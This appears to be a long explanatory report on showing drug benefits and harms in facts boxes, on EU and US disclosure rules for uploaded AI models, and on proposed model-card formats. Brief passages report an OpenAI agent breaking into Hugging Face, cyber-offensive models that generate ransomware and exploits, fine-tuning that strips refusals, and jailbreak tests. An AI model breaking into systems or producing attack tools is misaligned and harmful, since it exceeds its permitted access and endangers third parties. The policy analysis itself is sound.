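| Large weight gain | 1% | 3% |
| Heart attack | No data | No data |

Each percentage is an absolute risk, meaning the share of people in that group who had the outcome. Researchers use the word "risk" for good outcomes too. Subtracting one column from the other gives the effect of the drug:

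> effect = share with the drug − share without it

For migraines, 32 percent of people taking Tessoril got this improvement, compared with 20 percent of those taking the placebo. So out of 100 people who take the drug, about 12 get this improvement because of it, 20 would have had it anyway, and 68 don't get it. Nausea affected 15 percent of people on the drug and 9 percent on the placebo, so the drug accounts for only about 6 percentage points.

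An advertiser could say that Tessoril makes people 60 percent more likely to improve, since 32 is 1.6 times 20. A critic could say that it triples the risk of large weight gain. Both claims are true, but neither reveals the starting point, and the tripled risk amounts to two extra people in 100. Schwartz and Woloshin describe a real advertisement for the cholesterol drug Lipitor, which promised to cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". The risk fell from 2.8 to 1.5 percent over four years, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. (Their text assigns these two figures to the wrong groups.)

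The box for Abilify makes it easier to weigh the drug's benefit against its harm. An additional 11 percent of patients had a clinically important improvement in their depression, while an additional 21 percent developed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still. Journal articles about the same trials called the drug "well tolerated".

Some outcomes suit other units, such as minutes, which let readers decide for themselves whether the benefit is worth taking a pill. In the box for the sleeping pill Lunesta, people who took the drug fell asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 on a placebo, and slept 37 minutes longer, according to WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*.

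### Two trials with drug advertisements

In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published two randomised trials of the drug facts box. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, reports that 231 adults aged 35 to 70 took part in the trial about heartburn drugs and 219 in the one about heart drugs. *The Drug Facts Box*, MedPath's copy of a trial registration, says the team found participants by dialling random telephone numbers.

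Participants received printed advertisements for two drugs and returned their answers by mail. One group's advertisements came with the usual "brief summary", a page of text that print drug advertisements must include. The other group's came with Drug Facts Boxes instead. According to KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers*, the boxes also gave the year of each drug's approval and listed alternative treatments.

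The heartburn trial compared a proton pump inhibitor with an H2 blocker, two types of drug that reduce stomach acid. The heart trial compared a statin, which lowers cholesterol, with a blood thinner. Schwartz and Woloshin give the first result below, and Dartmouth Medicine, a university magazine, gives the other two:

| Trial | Result | Drug Facts Box | Usual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Chose the better drug | 68% | 31% |
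| Heartburn | Knew it was a lot more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Heart | Knew how much the statin reduced heart attacks | 72% | 9% |

In the heart trial, 65 percent of those with the usual summary overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but the trials compared the box with summaries that rarely gave figures for a drug's benefits, so readers of those summaries mostly had to guess. The trials show that many people can use trial data when they have it, which the FDA had doubted. The trials can't separate the effect of the table from the effect of the extra facts. Even with the box, nearly a third of people failed to choose the better heartburn drug.

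Schwartz and Woloshin had a financial interest in the idea too, as co-founders and shareholders of Informulary, a company that made such boxes.

### The same facts as a table and as text

Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested the effect of format alone. They recruited 2,305 people who matched the UK population on characteristics such as age and education. Each person read about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older adults. Half saw a fact box (a table much like Schwartz and Woloshin's), and half read the same information in prose.

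Everyone then answered 12 questions with the information still in front of them. One question was how many of 100 children who took antibiotics for an ear infection had a ruptured eardrum. They also said whether they would recommend the treatment if a relative were deciding about it. About six weeks later, they answered the same 12 questions from memory.

| Measure | Fact box | Text |
|---|---|---|
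| Correct answers with the information in view | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Correct answers from memory six weeks later | 29.8% | 27.7% |
| Would recommend the treatment | 63.4% | 61.3% |

People who read the fact box answered about one more question out of 12 correctly than the comparison group. People at every level of education seemed to benefit, and those least comfortable with numbers may have gained the most. Six weeks later, both groups had forgotten most of what they read, and the advantage had shrunk to about two percentage points.

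The format made no clear difference to the recommendation. Brick and colleagues had predicted this, because both treatments had benefits and harms and neither choice was plainly right. People can understand a treatment better and still make the same decision. The people who read the fact box were better informed, but they did not feel better informed.

One later result, however, is weak evidence that the format affected decisions. Six weeks later, before Brick and colleagues showed participants the information again, 65.4 percent of the fact-box group recommended treatment, compared with 58.5 percent of the text group. But the planned analysis, which compared how much each group's answers had changed, found no clear difference, and more than a quarter of the participants had dropped out by then.

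Earlier research probably overstated the benefits of fact boxes. Brick and colleagues counted 11 experiments in ten papers, and fact boxes did better in all of them. But most of the experiments didn't compare the box with a text that had the same content, and studies that found no benefit may never have been published. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a German guideline on health information could include only two small trials and made no clear recommendation on fact boxes.

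### Numbers, words and explanations

If a leaflet calls a side effect "rare" or "common", readers have to guess what share of patients that means. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a review of drug information, explains that people interpret such words differently and that adding numbers makes their interpretations more consistent. Woloshin co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent endorsement of his table.

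Many leaflets give no frequencies for side effects, even in words. US pharmacists hand out a Medication Guide with drugs that the FDA considers to have serious side effects. The guide for Abilify lists akathisia alongside headache and nausea but gives no frequency for any of them. In the depression trials, 25 percent of patients on Abilify had akathisia, compared with 4 percent on a placebo.

Numbers about a drug's risks may change people's attitudes to the whole drug as well as their knowledge of those risks. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with mock advertisements that prominently displayed figures on severe side effects. People who saw the figures thought the drug was riskier and were less likely to say they would ask a doctor about it. They also thought it was less effective, although the figures concerned only harm.

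How the number is written seems to matter less. In a national trial of 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages combined with frequencies such as "5 in 100", and sometimes better. Frequencies can also mislead. In Brick and colleagues' study, about 8 percent of the people who left comments mentioned the sample size, often because they thought "out of 100" meant researchers had studied only 100 people.

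Some facts need an explanation as well as a number. In another national trial of the same size, Schwartz and Woloshin asked people to choose between a cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks and one that only lowered cholesterol. Among people given a short note explaining the difference between the two kinds of result, 71 percent chose the first drug, compared with 59 percent of those not given the note. A note about the uncertain safety of new drugs had a larger effect, raising the share who chose an older, equally effective drug from 34 to 53 percent.

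### Short and long leaflets

There is little direct evidence that shortening a leaflet helps by itself. One experiment compared fact boxes with the FDA's drug information leaflets, which are long and hard to understand. But Brick and colleagues point out that the leaflets and fact boxes also contained different facts, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of length. A limited search found no trial that compared a long leaflet with a shorter one containing the same important information.

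There is also little evidence on what patients do after reading drug information. When the US began to introduce patient leaflets, researchers followed patients who received prototypes for three types of drug. According to *Role of Information Anxiety and Information Load*, the leaflets did not lead more patients to return their prescriptions or report side effects. This weighs against the fear that written warnings would scare patients away from treatment, though the study measured only a few kinds of behaviour and did not compare formats.

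### Why a table of numbers stays specific

None of these trials tested how companies would fill in a table if the law required one. But a table with fixed rows and columns makes boilerplate harder to write. "May cause nausea" could go on thousands of drug labels, while "Nausea: 15 percent with the drug, 9 percent with a placebo" describes the result of a particular trial. If a company copied those figures from another drug, an official with the trial data could see that they were wrong. Each new row in a table also needs a measurement, unlike a generic warning in a risk factor section, which a company can add with almost no effort.

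The second column also limits unnecessary entries. Many side effects on a long list are symptoms people often have anyway, such as headaches. If the percentages with and without the drug are the same, readers can ignore that row, so there is little reason to include it.

Standard package leaflets do not compare how often symptoms occur with and without the drug. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* (2018) reports a search of 5,644 citations that found no earlier research on whether readers could tell which listed symptoms a drug caused. In the paper's own randomised survey, leaflets with formats such as the Drug Facts Box improved people's understanding of side effects.

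Missing information is also easier to notice in a table. Schwartz and Woloshin give the example of Zometa, a drug for high calcium levels in cancer patients. Its label warned that an unapproved higher dose damages the kidneys but did not mention that the share of patients who died in the trials rose from 19 to 33 percent at that dose. A table with a row for deaths at each dose would have shown either both figures or an obvious blank.

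Wang and colleagues recommend showing gaps in the evidence as empty cells. They think this could make official information more credible, and cite research in which admitting uncertainty slightly reduced trust in a number but not necessarily in its source.

The blank appears in a drug facts box only if the manufacturer cannot delete the row. Schwartz and Woloshin therefore wrote a handbook with rules for choosing trials and outcomes. Seven FDA medical reviewers tested it in 2007 by drafting boxes. Schwartz and Woloshin hoped that FDA reviewers, rather than manufacturers, would eventually write the box for every new drug, since the reviewers had already studied the data.

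### What a table cannot supply

Filling in the table requires a suitable study. In a single-arm trial, every patient takes the drug, so the trial provides no direct comparison for the second column. Wang and colleagues report that the share of FDA approvals supported only by single-arm trials rose from about 4 percent in 1995–1997 to 17 percent in 2015–2017. Over the same period, the share supported by at least two main trials fell from over 80 percent to about 50 percent, so the figures in a table may also come from a single trial.

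Even a trial with a comparison group may not make the comparison a patient needs. Companies usually test a new drug against a placebo, but someone with depression may be choosing among more than 20 established drugs. Trials also often measure substitutes for what patients care about, such as tumour size instead of how long people live. A table can report a change in tumour size precisely without showing whether the drug helps anyone live longer.

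Companies can also choose accurate numbers that make a drug look better. The maker of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, announced that the drug had reduced patients' decline by 27 percent. The difference from a placebo was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and 12.6 percent of patients taking it had brain swelling. All three figures come from the same research, but someone who saw only the first would probably expect a much better drug. Fixed rules about which results to include make this selection harder, though whoever writes the rules still has to decide which outcomes matter.

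### What the FDA did with the evidence

The FDA has never required Drug Facts Boxes, although its advisory committee on risk communication called on it to consider them, and Congress did the same in 2010. The FDA replied that it needed another three to five years to study the evidence. It does not appear to have formally rejected the idea since.

FDA has instead pursued a different one-page document, called Patient Medication Information. The proposed rule, FDA's *Medication Guides* (2023), would require drug companies to write one for prescription drugs that people use outside hospital. FDA's *Patient Medication Information (PMI)* explains that FDA would approve each page and pharmacists would give it to patients with the drug. The new pages would replace the current Medication Guides over five years. A generic drug would generally carry the same page as the brand-name drug it copies.

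The new page would be short and have a standard layout, but it might not give figures for benefits and harms, as a Drug Facts Box does. The FDA's summary emphasizes directions for using the drug and other essential information, and does not mention such figures. The FDA tested prototypes against one another and against current Medication Guides to see what patients understood and remembered, but its summary does not give the results. The consumer group Public Citizen welcomed the proposal and asked for plain language and consumer testing.

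Public comments on the rule closed in November 2023, and the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda* (2025) still listed it under long-term actions in September 2025. The US health department moved it to the final rule stage in August 2026 (Craven, 2026, *This Week at FDA*), but as of early December the FDA does not appear to have issued the final rule. Agencies often miss the dates in these agendas, sometimes by years, according to *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026).

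The FDA is considering the opposite approach for broadcast advertising. Companies can currently mention a drug's major risks and direct people elsewhere for the rest. Eglovitch reports that the FDA planned to propose a rule in December 2026 requiring ads to summarise every side effect listed on the approved label. Viewers would hear about more side effects, but not necessarily how likely each one is.

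## What current laws and platform rules require of someone who uploads a model

As of early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States appears to require a typical Hugging Face uploader to publish safety test results. The strictest disclosure laws apply only to organizations that train very large models, and much of what those organizations must write goes to regulators rather than the public. A California law on training data probably covers many people who fine-tune models. Hugging Face bans some kinds of models but lets anyone publish a model without a card.

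### Three uploaders

Several of these laws apply only above a certain amount of computation, which lawmakers use as a rough sign of what a model can do. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. A common estimate for language models is:

> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

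Three invented uploaders show how the rules work in practice:

- A hobbyist fine-tunes that 8-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens of recipes and gives the result away.
- A company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of medical text, publishes the weights and sells a diagnostic product based on them.
- A laboratory trains a 400-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens and releases it under an open-source licence.

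| Uploader | Operations used to train the base model | Operations used by the uploader |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Medical company | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| Laboratory | No earlier model | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

### What the EU requires of a provider

The EU's AI Act sets duties for the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text (*Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

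Uploading such a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the EU market. The developer who uploads it is the provider, even if the developer lives outside the EU and charges nothing. Hugging Face is only the host. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*

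Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the Act as amended to July 2026, a provider has four main duties:

| Duty | Who sees the result |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including the testing process and results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Supply information on capabilities and limitations | Companies that build the model into their own products |
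| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | No duty to publish |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Everyone |

The public has a right to the training summary but not to the test results, which regulators must treat as confidential. In drug regulation, by contrast, FDA reviewers check the trial data and the public gets a label based on it.

Two annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of the documentation. Annex XI covers the file for regulators. The file must include the model's intended tasks, use policy, release date, architecture and number of parameters, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines also lists the training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption.

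Annex XII of the EU AI Act sets out the information that companies building on a model must receive. The European Commission lists the model's intended tasks, its use policy, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The information must be enough for these companies to understand the model's limitations, but the list does not include safety test results.

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a standard documentation form. The form has a field for any general-purpose model the provider modified, so it would record the base model many cards omit. The European Commission may reduce fines for providers who follow the Code. Those who don't have to explain their own methods and may receive more requests for information.

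The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the public training summary says that the summary should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The template covers synthetic data, meaning data that an AI model generated. A summary could therefore reveal that a model was trained on another model's answers, but it would not show how the model responds to dangerous requests.

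Providers have further duties if their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet this threshold. They must also test the model, including by trying to make it fail, and reduce the risks they find. They have to report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can apply these duties to a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

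### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission decided that they should become one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

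The hobbyist is far below the threshold. A third of 7.2 × 10²³ is 2.4 × 10²³, which is 100,000 times the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations the hobbyist used. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so we can compare training runs by tokens alone. The original developer used 15 trillion tokens, so the hobbyist would have to train on 5 trillion to reach the threshold. The medical company's 10 billion tokens are also only one five-hundredth of that amount.

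A hobbyist may also fall outside the rules because the Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include free releases but may not include a personal project.

If an uploader cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the threshold is instead fixed at a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The hobbyist and the medical company would still be below the threshold.

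Because of the fixed threshold, a gap in the original developer's documentation can give someone else legal duties. For the medical company's base model, the fixed threshold is about 63 times lower than the usual one. If the company had trained on 240 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, it would have used about 10²³ operations. It would then count as a provider only if it could not find out or estimate how much computation training the base model took.

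Merges are harder to classify. Combining two models' weights takes almost no computation, which suggests that the person who does it would not become a provider. But the Commission counts the computation that went into all the combined weights when estimating whether a merged model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. Two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations would produce a merge with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. It is unclear how this fits with the one-third test.

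A fine-tuner who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, such as the new training data. The European Commission expects few people to reach the threshold for becoming a provider at present. It says in its FAQ that the approach is meant to spare "the vast majority of developers."

### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documentation, although they still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. The European Commission sets three main conditions for the exemption:

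- The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.
- The provider cannot charge for the model, including by making it free for academics but not for businesses.
- The weights and information about the model's architecture and use must be public.

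A licence can still contain reasonable safety restrictions, such as a ban on uses that would seriously endanger the public. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4 percent of the 500 most downloaded models had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. They argue that the broad rights in these licences leave a developer little legal room to enforce a separate use policy.

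The condition on public information comes closest to a legal requirement for a model card. The provider must at least describe the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and how to integrate it into other software. But the text only has to be clear and specific enough for people to use, modify and distribute the model, so a provider could argue that a general warning about inaccurate answers is enough.

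The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly by treating open-source models as already transparent. Yet the Commission acknowledges that publishing a model's weights may reveal little about its training data, which is why the training summary remains compulsory. Weights also do not show which safety tests the developer ran or what the results were. Anyone with the weights can run new tests, but that takes time and expertise that many users lack.

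The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The laboratory's model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the laboratory has all the duties of a provider even though the model has an open-source licence.

An equally ambitious project could stay below the threshold by using a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token, because the usual estimate counts only those. For example, training a model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Its developer could use the open-source exemption unless other computation that counts, such as generating private synthetic data, pushed the total above 10²⁵ or the Commission decided that the model posed a systemic risk anyway.

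### Amendments to the AI Act in 2026

In 2026, the EU passed a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, the rules that matter most to the medical company. They will now apply from August 2, 2028 to AI inside regulated products and from December 2, 2027 to other high-risk systems, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

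These rules apply to complete systems rather than to weights. If the company's diagnostic product counts as high-risk, the company will have to give hospitals instructions that include the product's tested accuracy and known risks. Those instructions would be much more useful to a doctor than a training summary, but someone who downloads only the weights from Hugging Face would have no right to receive the instructions. Existing laws on medical devices can also apply to the product, whatever the model card contains.

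Since December 2, 2026, the amendments have also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists "nudification" apps as an example, which seems to include a Hugging Face Space that undresses people in photographs. It is less clear whether the ban covers model weights alone, since the Act treats models and systems separately.

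### California, New York and federal law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model that states its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone kill more than 50 people. The law allows developers to put all this in a model card.

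None of the three uploaders has to publish a safety report under California's SB 53. The laboratory used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model, and would have reached California's threshold of 10²⁶ only by training it on about 42 trillion tokens. Chae and colleagues point out that the EU and California both focus their safety disclosure rules on models above these high thresholds. A developer that uses between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations has to assess systemic risks under EU rules, but SB 53 does not require it to publish a safety report.

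California's training-data law, AB 2013, covers many more people. Since January 2026 it has required developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train generative AI that they offer to Californians. An illustrator could use a summary to find out where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

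AB 2013 appears to cover fine-tuners. Its definition of a developer includes a person who "substantially modifies" an AI system for public use, which can mean fine-tuning it in a way that materially changes how it works or performs. The law sets no minimum amount of computation and has no open-source exemption. The hobbyist would probably have to describe the recipes and disclose any use of synthetic data. However, the law refers to a "system or service", and it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as either.

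The medical company would probably have to publish a summary too, because it put its model on a public site. A version supplied only to a hospital's medical staff might not need one, since the law does not treat them as members of the public.

The AI company xAI is challenging AB 2013, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. On November 18, 2026, xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse that decision. The appeals court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI.

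New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Like SB 53, it covers large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and would not apply to any of the three uploaders.

The United States has no comparable federal disclosure law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. A limited search found no federal statute that overrides the California or New York laws.

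Some members of Congress want to add federal rules instead. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create a permanent AI Safety Board and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### What Hugging Face requires

Hugging Face could set stricter rules than any of these laws, because it controls what appears on its site. It has not done so for documentation, and all three uploaders could publish their models with an empty card or no card.

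Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed for cyberattacks, including those meant to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker. The ban may not cover models that lack safeguards but weren't designed for attacks, even though they can still be useful to an attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts.

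Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly. In October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 with "for offensive cyber" in its name. The same uploader's version without those words remained available to people who accepted certain conditions. Another uploader's version also stayed up, although its page said it was built for offensive cybersecurity and its creators said they had tested it by having it generate ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not others.

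A policy based on a model's purpose can also discourage uploaders from being open about that purpose. If Hugging Face judges purpose mainly by names and descriptions, an uploader can reduce the risk of removal by deleting the most informative words on the page. The model would be just as dangerous, but a company's security staff would find it harder to recognize.

### Which safety facts the rules would reveal

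| Rule | Hobbyist | Medical company | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU provider duties | No | No | Yes, including systemic-risk duties |
| EU high-risk rules | No | From August 2028, if its product qualifies | No, for the weights alone |
| AB 2013 training summary | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| SB 53 safety report | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Hugging Face content policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
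| Compulsory model card on Hugging Face | No | No | No |

For the hobbyist, this amounts to one probable duty, which concerns data. The six facts that readers need about a fine-tuned model fare as follows:

| Missing fact | What would reveal it | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the base model | EU documentation, if the fine-tuner is a provider | Regulators and companies that build on the model |
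| New training data and method | AB 2013, for the data only | Everyone |
| Whether anyone tested safety again | EU documentation, if the fine-tuner is a provider | Regulators |
| New result beside the base model's | No rule specifically requires it | Nobody, unless the uploader volunteers it |
| Test conditions | EU documentation, if the fine-tuner is a provider | Regulators |
| Use of another model's outputs | AB 2013 in general terms | Everyone |

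The EU entries rarely apply to fine-tuned models, because few of the people who make these models qualify as providers. AB 2013 is the only one of these laws likely to produce public information about the hobbyist's model. Readers of a summary would learn that the model was trained on 50 million tokens of recipes, but not that this training might have weakened its refusals, because the law does not require a safety test.

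The laboratory has to test its model and record the results, mainly for the AI Office. A company that builds on the model would receive information about its limitations. A hobbyist who only wants to fine-tune the model, not build it into an AI product, would have to rely on whatever the laboratory chose to put in the card.

### The first filings and requests

Early reports suggest that many developers have done little to comply with the EU's public disclosure rule. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many published only brief training summaries or none. In August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they were complying with copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published the training form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

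The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of some of the most advanced models were also asked about security, outside testing and how they monitor use after release. Companies that build on a model now have a channel for reporting a provider that gives them inadequate documentation. This could help, because these companies are more likely than a regulator to notice missing information.

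The AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered about two hacking incidents were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In one incident, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these events.

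Even complete filings could leave out important judgements. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers have to decide what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these decisions as such. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) makes a similar criticism of the EU and California training summaries, which can list what is in a dataset without explaining the standards developers used to build it. A safety score is hard to interpret without knowing how the developer made these testing decisions. If a developer stopped testing after the first good result, for example, the score would look the same as one from a much longer series of tests.

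This evidence comes from journalists, a lawyer and commentators. A limited search found no audit that graded many filings under these laws, as researchers have done for model cards and company reports. It also found no fines issued under the general-purpose model rules as of early December. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2, 2025, do not have to comply until August 2027, so filings for many older models may not exist yet.

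### Whether to spare small uploaders

The practical case for exempting hobbyists is strong. The unit that evaluates models for the EU had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, or over 80,000 for each staff member. If every uploader had to file safety documentation, the AI Office could check almost none of it, and uploaders would probably use software to write much of it. The history of company risk-factor disclosures suggests that requiring people to write about risk can produce a lot of text with little information.

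Small uploaders might also stop sharing their work. A European Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many EU businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. They depend on adapting other people's, and a company that fixes a model's poor Estonian or adds support for a rare disease should not need a legal department to publish the result. The Commission also made the one-third test relative to the size of the original model so that people who modify small models would not face a stricter rule than those who modify large ones.

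This approach relies on computation, which is a poor guide to changes in safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B much less safe with 5,000 ordinary training examples. Even if each example had 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of the threshold for the hobbyist's model. Deliberately removing a model's refusals can also take very little computation.

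The European Commission could in principle treat such a person as a provider, because the computation threshold is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A change that left a small chatbot more willing to give dangerous medical advice would probably not meet that test. The Commission also tells developers in its FAQ that fine-tuners become providers only when they exceed the one-third threshold, so few would expect the rules to apply to them.

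Supporters of the exemption can reply that the original developer's documentation still covers the base model, but that documentation cannot show how fine-tuning changed the model's refusals.

Lawmakers could set the threshold by downloads instead of computation. The 200 most popular models on Hugging Face account for about half of all downloads, so a rule for widely used models would exempt nearly every hobbyist and still cover much of what people run. The main drawback is that thousands of people could be using a model before the rule applied to it.

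## How proposed model-card formats hold up against this evidence

Researchers and developers have tried at least five ways to get more useful information into model cards: a detailed safety template, checkboxes, cards built from published test results, risk text written by a language model, and fields that software fills in. None requires uploaders to publish a fine-tuned model's safety results beside its base model's. Uploaders would struggle to fill in that comparison with boilerplate, and Hugging Face could produce much of it automatically.

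### Seven questions for any format

The research on company filings and drug labels suggests seven questions to ask about a format:

1. Does each field need a fact about this model? Investors reacted more strongly to risk factors that contained names, dates and amounts.
2. Is there a comparison? The placebo column in a Drug Facts Box shows how much of an outcome is due to the drug.
3. Can readers see a blank? An empty table cell is easy to notice, while a missing sentence is not.
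4. Can readers see what changed? Changes to risk factors predicted poor returns, but most investors seem to have missed them.
5. Is generic text separate? If not, general warnings pile up around the few that matter.
6. Can someone check the answer? FDA reviewers have the trial data behind a drug label.
7. Does a false answer cost the writer anything? Companies can face lawsuits over misleading risk factors, but a hobbyist risks very little.

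These questions test whether a format would stay informative if thousands of reluctant people had to use it. A card could pass on all seven and still make nobody safer, because users might not read it. The ratings in this table are rough judgements:

| | Safety template | Tick boxes | Evaluation Cards | Generated risk text | Automatic fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about this model | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
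| Comparison | Optional | No | Sometimes | No | Rarely |
| Visible blank | Mostly | Unclear | Yes | No | Partly |
| Visible changes | Mostly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Generic text separate | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Checkable answer | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Rarely | Often |
| Cost of a false answer | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little |

The last row is the same in every column because only a regulator, a court or the website that hosts the model can impose a penalty.

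### A safety template for open-weight models

The most detailed proposal is Chae and colleagues' safety card for open-weight models. It has nine parts and focuses on where a model's behaviour came from.

Uploaders list the base model and its exact version, then name any other model that influenced the new one and tick how it did so, for example by generating training examples or scoring answers. They can also estimate what share of the training data came from that model.

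The next part covers alignment history, meaning the training that shaped the model's refusals and values. For each stage, the uploader states whether the feedback came from people or from an AI system. If it came from an AI system, the uploader names the system and says how much of its feedback people verified.

The safety tests cover five situations: a direct harmful request, a paraphrase, a fictional framing, a gradual build-up over several messages, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards). The sample answer for the first is "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative". The uploader adds the number of requests, the date and who or what judged the responses.

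Chae and colleagues also set rules for fine-tuned models. Results apply only to the release the developer tested. Someone who adapts the model may link to the original safety card but not copy it word for word, and must repeat the tests after a significant change. Chae and colleagues recommend a spot check even after a small change.

A completed template would supply most of the facts missing from today's cards, but it could still leave out how the model's safety compares with the base model's. Uploaders can tick a box to show that they compared the two, but the only column for the result is in an optional section on benchmarks (standard tests).

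Chae and colleagues rank benchmarks below origin because they think readers can't fully understand a model's safety without knowing which systems influenced it. That is reasonable, but a model's origin is a poor substitute for safety test results, because Han and Takahashi's tests found some derivatives of the same model much safer than the official version and others much less safe.

The template also lets uploaders tick two statements that are true of practically every open-weight model. One is that safety properties do not automatically pass to derivatives, and the other is that no technical mechanism enforces limits on use. These belong on a shared page rather than on each model's card.

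The amount of work required is a serious objection. The template has more than a hundred boxes to fill in, and a hobbyist would also have to run the tests. The Hugging Face employee who wrote cards for Liang and colleagues needed about 40 minutes for each one without running any tests.

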